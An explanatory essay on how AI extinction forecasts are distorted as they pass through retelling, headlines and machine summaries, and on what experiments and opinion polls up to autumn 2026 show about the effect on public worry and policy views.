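Reposting keeps the exact words of a post, even if it separates them from a caveat elsewhere. A person who retells a forecast has to choose new words. In a group chat of journalists, none of whom covered technology, a friend asked Forlini for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse". The friend may have been joking, but the phrase includes no probability or date and implies that the event is certain.

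Researchers study retelling with transmission chains, in which each person passes on what they have learned to the next. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) gave the first person in each ten-person chain a set of articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical.

The messages about triclosan became shorter and less accurate as they passed from person to person, and different chains ended up with very different messages. Participants passed on their sense of how dangerous triclosan was more reliably than they passed on the facts. They tended to select and adjust information to fit their existing views, which influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations of the same process, small initial leanings grew with repeated retelling, even though the original articles had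 presented both sides.

This suggests that as people retell an AI forecast, "more than 10%" and "within the next decade" would disappear long before the impression that AI is dangerous. If the people in the chain think the whole subject is science fiction, the impression that it is nonsense would probably survive instead. The experiment tested neither case, and a single percentage is easier to remember than a set of articles about a chemical, so it may last longer.

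*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (2020), a later experiment on triclosan, found less amplification under stress. Participants read six articles for three minutes each, then had 17 minutes to write a message informing somebody else. The result is evidence against assuming that alarmed readers exaggerate more when they retell what they have read.

*The Dynamics of Distortion* (Melumad, Meyer and Kim, 2021) covers ten experiments with more than 11,000 participants. As people successively summarised news stories for one another, opinions and interpretations gradually replaced the facts, and the tone became more negative. The effect was stronger when the person retelling the story believed they knew more about it than their audience. Such people want to explain what the news means as well as what happened, and they use negativity to hold attention.

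Within days, commentary on the two posts had shifted in a similar way. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes Hubinger's figure accurately, but his title turns one employee's estimate into a threat from the whole company. Newport is a computer scientist who doubts that present methods can produce superintelligence, and he wrote to make readers angry at the companies rather than afraid of extinction. His piece has the confident guidance and negative slant that Melumad and colleagues describe, but they studied chains of summaries rather than blog titles, and an opinion writer is expected to give opinions.

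Retelling and sharing also favour different material. In the first experiment in *From Storytelling to Facebook* (2022), 1,080 people in Britain, arranged in chains of three, read and rewrote short stories. Half the chains got a version with one negative, disgusting or threatening detail, and the rest got a neutral version. Threatening details survived retelling better than neutral ones, but they gave no advantage when a second group only had to decide whether to share the same stories. Negative content did better in both tests. People may therefore remember a frightening forecast without being especially keen to repost it.

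Reassurance can also spread further than a warning. In the online network experiment *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, participants could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals about a possible disaster. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round. After that, the warnings spread further, apparently because the groups had learned from experience. The first-round result may be more relevant to extinction, since nobody would survive to learn from it.

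### Machine summaries

When a language model summarises an article, it also leaves out some qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the source supported. A summary might turn a result about the participants in one study into a claim about people in general, put a past finding into the present tense so that it sounds like a lasting truth, or turn a description into a recommendation.

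Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking a model to avoid inaccuracies produced more broad conclusions than simply asking for a summary. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee then compared machine summaries with human-written ones and found an odds ratio of 4.85, which they describe in the abstract as "nearly five times more likely". As with the Cardiff odds ratios, reading an odds ratio this way overstates the difference in frequency.

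The same habits would distort a survey forecast, for example by presenting the respondents' median as the view of researchers in general, as Gizmodo's headline did with the 5%.

Chatbots that answer questions about the news must also find the right article. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%.

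The broadcasters exaggerated their own finding when they said in the press release that AI assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". An answer could count towards the 45% because it lacked a proper source, even if everything in it was true. A better figure for how often the content itself was seriously wrong is 20%.

Some of the wrong answers were out of date. Weeks after Pope Francis died, assistants still named him as pope. Chatbots could make the same error about when AGI is forecast to arrive, because forecasters revise their dates several times a year and the old articles stay online. A chatbot that found only the coverage from January 2026 would miss Kokotajlo's revision in April.

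In an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, assistants also got quotations wrong: 13% of those they attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. Apple's automatic news alerts had already shortened a BBC notification into the false claim that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had shot himself. These alerts were even shorter than headlines and appeared under the broadcaster's name. Apple suspended the feature for news in January 2025, after the BBC complained.

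AI companies have since replaced all the models in these studies with far more capable ones, so the 2025 percentages are not a reliable guide to assistants in December 2026. Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make summaries more accurate, though, because the older models made these mistakes even though they could understand the text.

A recent example is the 650 KENI article of September 2026, which is tagged "ai-assisted". The text correctly gives Hubinger's figure, his time horizon and his view that current models pose a low risk, but the headline uses the word "soon". The tag doesn't show whether software or a person wrote the headline, and human editors have long made the same change.

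### Why a true warning can spread like a false one

According to Forlini, Coxon's thread had more than 150 million views by 10 September. A view on X only means that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. Even so, earlier warnings with much the same message got far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the thread with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which got about one million in two days.

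One explanation is the availability cascade, which Kuran and Sunstein described in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. A widely repeated warning comes to mind easily and so seems more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Some repeat it because they take other people's belief as evidence, and others because appearing unconcerned when everyone else is worried could hurt their reputation.

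A large crowd's agreement may reflect very little evidence. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false, and each person has private evidence that is right two times out of three. They announce their opinions in turn. If the first two both say the warning is true, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. A third person whose own evidence points the other way should halve those odds to 2 to 1, and so will still say it is true. Everyone after that is in the same position. A thousand people may endorse the warning, but the odds are still 4 to 1, because only the first two added any information.

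Kuran and Sunstein mostly discussed scares that they thought had led to poor regulation, such as the one over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. But Lichtenberg writes that a cascade can amplify a true warning "exactly as readily" as a false one. That is slightly too strong for the example, in which the first two people both endorse a true warning 44% of the time and a false one 11% of the time. If their private evidence is right only 51% of the time, the figures are 26% and 24%. Most people have almost no evidence of their own about whether AI will cause extinction, so Lichtenberg is close to right on this subject. The size of the audience is therefore very weak evidence of whether Coxon's colleagues have good reason to be afraid.

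The replies from other AI researchers are more informative, but mainly about Coxon's claim that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Each researcher who agreed was direct evidence for that claim. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called the sentiment common among her peers. The replies are weaker evidence about whether AI really will kill everyone, because the researchers know one another and have heard the same arguments. Lambert, who considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, thinks that life inside the companies distorts people's judgement. But staff can see unreleased models that he can't.

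Coverage can also make agreement look greater than it is. Zeteo's full headline referred to nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon". One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways, but that he didn't know his probabilities "on literal extinction". Chivers (2026) reported Paul Christiano's warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Such a loss of control need not mean extinction, but a reader counting the experts who agree with Hubinger's forecast would include Christiano.

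Chance and planning probably both contributed to the cascade. Interconnects reports that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and that Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked safety groups to help spread the thread, but doubts that anyone expected the result. The public was already uneasy about data centres and AI agents that had hacked real companies that summer. Sharma's warning seven months earlier had reached a calmer audience, and Hubinger hadn't replied to it with a number.

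## What experiments show about the effect on belief and policy preferences

The article under a misleading headline often reports the forecast correctly, but reading it may not correct the impression the headline gave. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, found that misleading headlines affected what people remembered and concluded even when they had read the whole article. None of those articles was about AI. Experiments on AI mostly measure instead whether an alarming message makes people more worried than no message. It usually makes them slightly more worried, while their views on policy tend to change less.

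### Reading past the headline

In the first of two experiments, 51 students at the University of Western Australia read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. Every story described a small recent rise and a larger long-term fall. Half saw a headline that matched the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and the rest saw one like "Number of Burglaries Going Up". Burglaries in the story had recently gone up, so the second headline was misleading but not false, much like "Expert names 2027 as likeliest year for AGI" above a forecast with a median of 2030.

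The students then took a quiz on what they had read. Those with the matching headline averaged 58% and those with the misleading one 46%, according to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*. The magazine described this as scoring "12 percent worse", which understates the effect, because the gap of 12 percentage points is about a fifth of the higher score.

Opinion pieces, on subjects such as genetically modified food, gave a different result. The headline did not affect how well students remembered them, but it did influence the conclusions they drew. This may be the more worrying result for AI forecasts, because someone could correctly remember that an expert said "10% within a decade" and still accept the headline's interpretation of that figure.

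Ecker and colleagues think the headline steers readers towards one interpretation before they start the article, and that readers then struggle to update their memory when the article contradicts it. In their second experiment, 47 students read crime reports with a photograph of one person involved. They rated a pictured victim less favourably when the headline was about the culprit.

These samples are small, and the memory result has not always been replicated. When other researchers gave 138 college students articles with accurate or misleading headlines, the two groups remembered the articles equally well. The misleading headline did affect the students' inferences, but only for an article about stem cell research. It seems that the impression a headline gives can persist even after someone reads the article, but it is much less clear how often this happens.

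### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose researchers divide people at random into three groups and ask everyone how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. People who saw no headline give an average of 12%. People who saw an accurate headline about an expert's forecast give 18%. People who saw a distorted headline, which dropped the expert's "if someone builds superintelligence", give 21%. The researchers can calculate three differences:

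- the total effect is distorted minus none, 21 − 12 = 9 points
- the forecast's own effect is accurate minus none, 18 − 12 = 6 points
- the distortion effect is distorted minus accurate, 21 − 18 = 3 points

The total effect is always the sum of the effect of accurate reporting and the added effect of distortion. Without the accurate headline for comparison, the researchers would have found a 9-point rise and might have attributed all of it to distortion. Two-thirds of the rise would remain if every newspaper reported the forecast accurately.

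The same calculation applies when a headline plays the risk down. Suppose a fourth group sees "Expert sees non-zero chance of AI catastrophe" and gives an average estimate of 13%. The total effect is only 1 point, so the headline would seem hardly to matter if we compared it only with no headline. But the distortion effect is minus 5 points, because the vague wording removed most of the concern the forecast would otherwise have caused.

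An exaggerated headline could also leave readers less worried than the actual forecast would have, if a claim like "AI will end the world in 2027" strikes them as ridiculous.

In the burglary experiment, all the students read the same articles and only the headline varied, so Ecker and colleagues estimated the effect of distortion, though on memory and reasoning rather than fear. An experiment that compares an AI headline with no headline can estimate the forecast's own effect if the headline is accurate, or the total effect of the forecast and its distortion if it is not.

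### The distortion effect in health news

The best estimates of how distorted reporting affects beliefs come from health news. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 published news stories that made drugs look more effective or safer than the research showed with versions rewritten to remove the spin. In the trials, 900 members of an online community for patients and carers each read one version of a story and rated how likely the treatment was to help patients, from 0 to 10.

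For drugs tested only on animals or cells, the average was 7.5 among readers of the original stories, which contained spin, and 5.8 among readers of the corrected versions. The averages were 7.6 and 5.8 for early trials on people, and 7.2 and 4.9 for later randomised trials. On average, readers of the originals thought the drug would probably work, while readers of the corrected versions were roughly undecided.

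However, Boutron and colleagues not only removed the spin from the corrected stories but also added warnings, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cell cultures win approval for use in patients. A reader who learns that will probably become more doubtful about the drug even if the rest of the story is unchanged. Similarly, if an experiment compared an exaggerated AI headline with an accurate one that also quoted Hinton's remark about wild guesses, some of the difference in readers' beliefs would come from the remark. When several stories had covered the same study, the researchers also chose the one with the most spin, so a typical distorted story probably has a smaller effect.

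*Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* describes two experiments that varied only the headline and how much of the article people saw. In the larger one, 1,674 US adults saw a story about science, health or the environment. The accurate headline for one story was "Researchers eliminated HIV in 30% of test mice". The exaggerated version left out the 30% and used "living animals" in place of "mice".

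Everyone then answered three questions that tested whether they recognised the facts and three that tested whether they could apply them. People who saw an exaggerated headline got about 0.4 fewer right on each set. The gap was just under 0.2 among people who read the full article, so reading on only partly made up for a bad headline.

The exaggerated headlines did not change how much at risk people felt. The result was the same in the smaller experiment, in which 629 people saw a story that linked white wine to skin cancer. However, the researchers asked people whether they were in danger because *they* drank a lot of white wine, and someone who never drinks has no reason to agree, however frightening the headline. The danger from an AI catastrophe would not depend on personal habits in this way, so this result is a poor guide to how an exaggerated extinction forecast would affect people.

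### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some saw five headlines with opening text about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, or five about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

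The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about as much as if one person in four had moved up one point and nobody else had changed their rating. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which is smaller relative to the scale.

Hoes and Gilardi specified 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four of that many tests would look statistically significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. The effects on the five-point scale remained significant after the adjustment, but the one on the ten-point scale did not. The headlines probably have an effect, but its size depends on how the question is asked.

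The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they thought those harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. The third experiment, which had more participants, did not reproduce this result. In every group of that experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

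This is good evidence that reading a few frightening headlines doesn't immediately make people worry less about other things. It is weaker evidence against the broader complaint that extinction stories take up news coverage, money and politicians' time that present harms deserve, because a survey of individuals can't measure any of those.

It is also hard to tell which of the three effects Hoes and Gilardi estimated. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results, but they did not sort the headlines by how faithfully each reported a forecast. The rise in concern could therefore be the forecasts' own effect, the total effect of distorted forecasts, or some of each. Citing the experiments as proof that media exaggeration frightens people assumes that the headlines were exaggerated.

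### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether it matters how soon a forecast says AI will cause job losses. Their March 2024 experiment with 2,440 US adults is summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different date for each group. A control group read no forecast.

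Taken together, the people who read a forecast were more concerned about technology causing unemployment than the control group. But an earlier date generally didn't make them more concerned. A warning about 2060, when many respondents would have retired, seems to have raised concern about as much as a warning about 2026. None of the forecasts had a clear effect on support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or public money for retraining.

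Comparing any of these groups with the control group measures the effect of the forecast that group read. Comparing the groups with each other approximates the effect of distortion, since a newspaper that changed "by 2060" to "by 2026" would introduce the same difference. In this experiment, that change would have misinformed readers about the forecast but made little difference to how worried they were.

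One possible reason is that people didn't believe the early date. In March 2024, 2026 was less than three years away, and a reader who had seen a chatbot invent a reference might well have dismissed the idea that its successors would soon take people's jobs. If so, the experiment doesn't rule out that a more believable date would increase worry.

Another possibility is that people already expected dates this early. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research group, the median American expected AI with "general intelligence" in two years and human-level AI in five. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the scholarly paper on the survey, calls the public's timelines "surprisingly short". For someone with those views, 2026 or 2030 was about what they expected, and 2060 should have been reassuring. The answers look rather imprecise,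 though, because people who expect general intelligence three years before human-level AI may not have a firm idea of what either term means.

Expectations also differ by country. In Sweden, many respondents to the survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away. The same forecasts should affect Swedes more than Americans if Americans were unmoved because the early dates were familiar, but even less if Americans found the dates absurd. Researchers could test these explanations by running the experiment in Sweden and then asking participants when they expect the job losses to happen.

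People may also have believed the date but not cared much about it. Menon and Zhang connect their results to a larger body of research in which making a danger feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

The experiment is now hard to apply to current readers. Its most alarming forecast was for 2026, which is almost over, so it can't be repeated. An equivalent forecast today would be for 2028, and people would read it after hearing Nvidia's chief executive announce that AGI has arrived and AI researchers warn about extinction within a decade. Many would presumably find a two-year forecast easier to believe than they did in 2024, but many would also have heard it already and so have less reason to change their minds. A result from March 2024 can't show which effect would be larger.

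Even for 2024, the finding of "no effect on policy preferences" leaves room for a small effect. If the four groups were of equal size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, the difference between the control group and everyone who read a forecast would then have a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of three points.

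### From worry to policy

Longer and more one-sided messages have changed opinions about policy, though by less than they changed opinions about AI. In May 2024, researchers gave some US adults a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, including surveillance and harm to education, and gave others only a short definition of AI. The article reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. A similar article about AI's benefits made people more favourable towards AI but did not reduce support for regulation.

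In an earlier test, researchers used a single sentence that included the claim that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such message. Length could explain much of the difference between the two tests. But the researchers who used long articles also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the text, and this rule could not apply to the control group, which had no article. The remaining article readers may have been more attentive than the control group and most people who read the news.

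Both tests compared a message with no message. The 400-word article was not a forecast, so its effect is at best a rough indication of what a long, gloomy feature about a forecast might do.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on AI, automation and jobs, run in late 2024 with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and the control group read none. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and why. The table shows how each statement changed the answers compared with the control group, in percentage points.

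| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that to about 71%, so most of the people who wanted intervention after reading it would have wanted it anyway. The statements also ended with promises. The pessimistic one promised to protect workers from AI, so its readers were responding to a policy proposal as well as a prediction.

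The balanced statement is the most relevant to distortion. It described the future as uncertain and covered both the good and the bad effects AI might have, but it still increased demand for intervention by more than half as much as the pessimistic statement did. If we treat the pessimistic statement as the balanced one without the uncertainty and the good effects, removing them increased demand by a further 2.7 points. This is only loosely a distortion effect, because the balanced statement was not an expert's forecast and the pessimistic one was not a report of it. But it does suggest that a fair account of a worrying subject can have much of the effect that an alarming one has.

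When the researchers asked about particular policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulating technology companies, redistribution and education. Perhaps thinking about AI and jobs makes people keener on government action, regardless of the message that prompted it. Something similar may have happened to Menon and Zhang's respondents, who became more concerned after reading any forecast, regardless of the date it gave. In both experiments the control group read nothing on the subject, so comparisons with that group mix the effect of a message's content with the effect of being reminded of the issue.

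Battiston and colleagues also invited people to choose a petition and later gave them a link to sign it on Change.org. In the control group, 45% said they were willing to sign one, and the optimistic and balanced statements reduced that share by about three percentage points. Only around 3% of the whole sample actually signed. If a headline leads people to say they support a policy, very few of them may therefore act on it.

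Campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that the risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction ranked last in every demographic group. The researchers offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

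*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had all seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people then alive remembered bombed cities. This is plausible, but the message test can't show that it is right, or which of the three explanations accounts for the poor result for extinction. The test also compared messages about different subjects, such as children's mental health and extinction, rather than more and less accurate versions of the same forecast, so it estimates none of the three effects.

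Trippenbach and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi's, because a headline can persuade someone that AI might cause a catastrophe without making that person want to join a campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they looked for the messages most likely to do that, which may not include an accurate forecast.

There may also be a simpler reason why frightening forecasts have little effect on policy preferences. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents in the consultancy's first round of research supported six AI policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If people who expect no catastrophe already want these policies, for reasons such as privacy or distrust of large companies, then persuading them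 that a catastrophe is likely won't add much support. This finding comes from survey answers rather than an experiment, and it concerns fairly mild policies. A forecast might matter more to someone deciding whether to ban superintelligence.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the most striking change in any of this research. People answered the same survey before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, and their median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked their own questions afterward.

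The 20-point rise in the median within an hour exaggerates how much people's answers changed. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median could therefore only stay at 50% or jump to a value like 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers could be matched, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

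The change was mostly among people less familiar with the arguments. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about them, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are far too few to show that experts resist such arguments, but someone who has heard a case many times probably learns less from hearing it again. If so, a forecast should affect people most the first time they encounter it, which may well be in a headline.

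The study had no control group that answered twice without attending the talk. Ordinary changes in opinion can't explain much over a single evening, because hardly any news could have reached the audience between the surveys. The larger problem is that people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may feel expected to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. Only about half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. If sceptics were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the average would overstate how worried the audience was. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

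The event is best seen as a test of how a long, mostly one-sided argument affects people who chose to hear it. The difference between the two surveys is a rough substitute for comparing that argument with no argument. It doesn't measure distortion, because everyone heard Soares's views from Soares himself. The result would be easy to distort, however, because the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and was conditional on AI companies going ahead largely unimpeded.

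### Accurate against distorted

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read an accurate or a distorted version of the same expert AI forecast. The health studies suggest that distortion can have a large effect, while Menon and Zhang's results on forecast dates suggest that the effect can be close to zero. Neither can replace a direct test, because a drug story differs greatly from an extinction forecast and changing the date is only one way to distort a forecast.

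Hubinger's post would suit such a test because real outlets have already written the headlines. One group could see "Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI killing all humans above 10% within a decade", a second could see Chen's version, with 10% by 2030, and a third could see only that a researcher thinks the chance is "non-zero". A control group could see a headline on a different subject. Half of each group would then read an accurate article. The researchers could ask for probabilities by 2030 and by 2036, since Chen's headline might affect only the nearer estimate, and ask again a week later to see whether any difference lasts.

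The distortion effect is harder to detect than the total effect because it is usually smaller. If individual answers in the invented example have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is plausible for a question on which some people say 0% and others 90%, an experiment would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point total effect. It would need about 1,090 in each group to detect the 3-point distortion effect, because an effect a third of the size requires nine times as many people. A sample that large is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi had 4,800 people in four groups in their third experiment.

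There also seem to be no experiments on how people respond when they learn how far AI experts agree about the risk. Researchers have often run such experiments on climate change, by telling people that about 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing it. An AI version would be more complicated, because the surveys show a wide spread of probabilities and no position that nearly everyone shares. Someone who reads "Half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance" learns that experts are worried and that they disagree. A headline that presents one number as the experts' shared view, as Gizmodo's did with the 5%, might make readers trust the forecast more.

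## How public opinion and politicians responded to widely reported forecasts

Experiments can isolate a headline's effect on readers, but they usually measure it only within minutes of reading. Opinion polls cover years of real headlines, but their results also reflect everything else that happened in those years. Americans' worry about AI ending the human race fell for more than a year after the extinction warnings of 2023, then climbed back. We would not expect this pattern if each new round of headlines simply added to people's fear. Pollsters reported much higher figures in the autumn of 2026, but they had asked different questions.

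### The same question since 2023

Our World in Data, a website about long-term global trends, points out that few polls have asked comparable questions about AI over many years. The best series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race".

| When YouGov interviewed people | Very or somewhat concerned |
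|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers around the world reported it, but YouGov (2023) found slightly less concern in November than in April. The "5% chance of extinction" headlines followed in January 2024. The trade site MarketingProfs reported that concern had dropped to 36% by the end of that year.

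The rise in 2025 fits the timing of the headlines better. YouGov (2025) found that concern rose from 37% in March to 43% in June, and both *AI 2027* and Amodei's forecast about white-collar jobs came out between those polls. But the June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll's was similar, the margin on the difference is √(4² + 4²), or nearly 6 points, which the rise barely exceeds.

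By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity had risen among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the newer poll. YouGov's summary doesn't date the new interviews, so the rise among liberals shouldn't be attributed to the posts by Coxon and Hubinger on 8 September.

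The rise did not extend to conservatives. Frightening headlines could explain that only if conservatives saw different ones or trusted them differently. People may instead have taken their lead from politicians, since President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction. The divide looks fairly recent. In data from October 2025, Travis M. of the research group Clearer Thinking found that politics made no significant difference to overall concern about AI. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The table omits the poll's overall figure of 41%, which is close to the others, because the question didn't mention AI.

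In Britain, YouGov asked on 10 September 2026, two days after the posts, whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect. The answers can't extend the American series, because a person can think extinction is possible without worrying about it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings, describes a rising trend, but "impact" covers much more than extinction. A month later, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* identified privacy and trust as the main worries and reported that half of Britons used AI every week.

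### Whether the question creates the worry

After YouGov's first poll in April 2023, people complained on social media that its earlier questions had influenced the answers. Before being asked how concerned they were about AI ending humanity, the 20,810 adults had answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran the poll again with 1,000 people, dropping the question on intelligence and moving the one about profound risks to later. It also listed eight other possible causes of extinction and let the one in ten who thought AI couldn't end humanity skip the question about concern. As in the first poll, 46% said they were concerned.

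That is reassuring but not conclusive, because YouGov changed several things at once. Removing the mention of profound risks may have lowered concern, and the long list of ways to die may have raised it.

Other answers in the repeat survey are a reason to interpret the word "concerned" cautiously. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each. Fewer respondents were concerned about the human race ending for any reason (43%) than about AI ending it. This is inconsistent, because a single cause can't be likelier than all causes together. AI researchers' answers about loss of control had the same inconsistency.

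"Concerned" also reflects both how likely people think an event is and how bad they think it would be. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned about it.

### The polls of autumn 2026

The pollster Public First interviewed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, less than a week after the posts. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Of all respondents, 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". Two weeks later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. In a poll from before the warnings, only 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and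 don't care*, 2026).

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| *Politico*, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, 27–30 June 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
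| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |

Much of the difference between these four results probably comes from the wording of the questions, not from a sharp rise in fear between June and September 2026. Quinnipiac's question contains "could", "potentially" and "threaten", so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned. YouGov's question uses the much stronger phrase "will cause the end". The Argument, an American magazine, asked how likely extinction was, so its 27% would not include people who were worried but thought extinction improbable.

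The response options also affect the results. In YouGov's November 2023 poll, 11% of respondents didn't say whether they were concerned, compared with only 2% in Quinnipiac's telephone poll. Excluding that 11% raises YouGov's 43% to about 48%, so undecided respondents explain a few points of the gap between the polls, but far from all of it.

Two further polls measured concerns broader than extinction. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though not necessarily by killing them. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC Center poll chose "too fast", an answer that could reflect more everyday concerns, such as a parent's worry about homework.

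*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, November 2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI. All five found more negative views than positive, but the size of the positive group depended on whether people could choose a middle answer. When the Pew Research Center offered "equally concerned and excited", 37% chose it and 9% said they were more excited than concerned.

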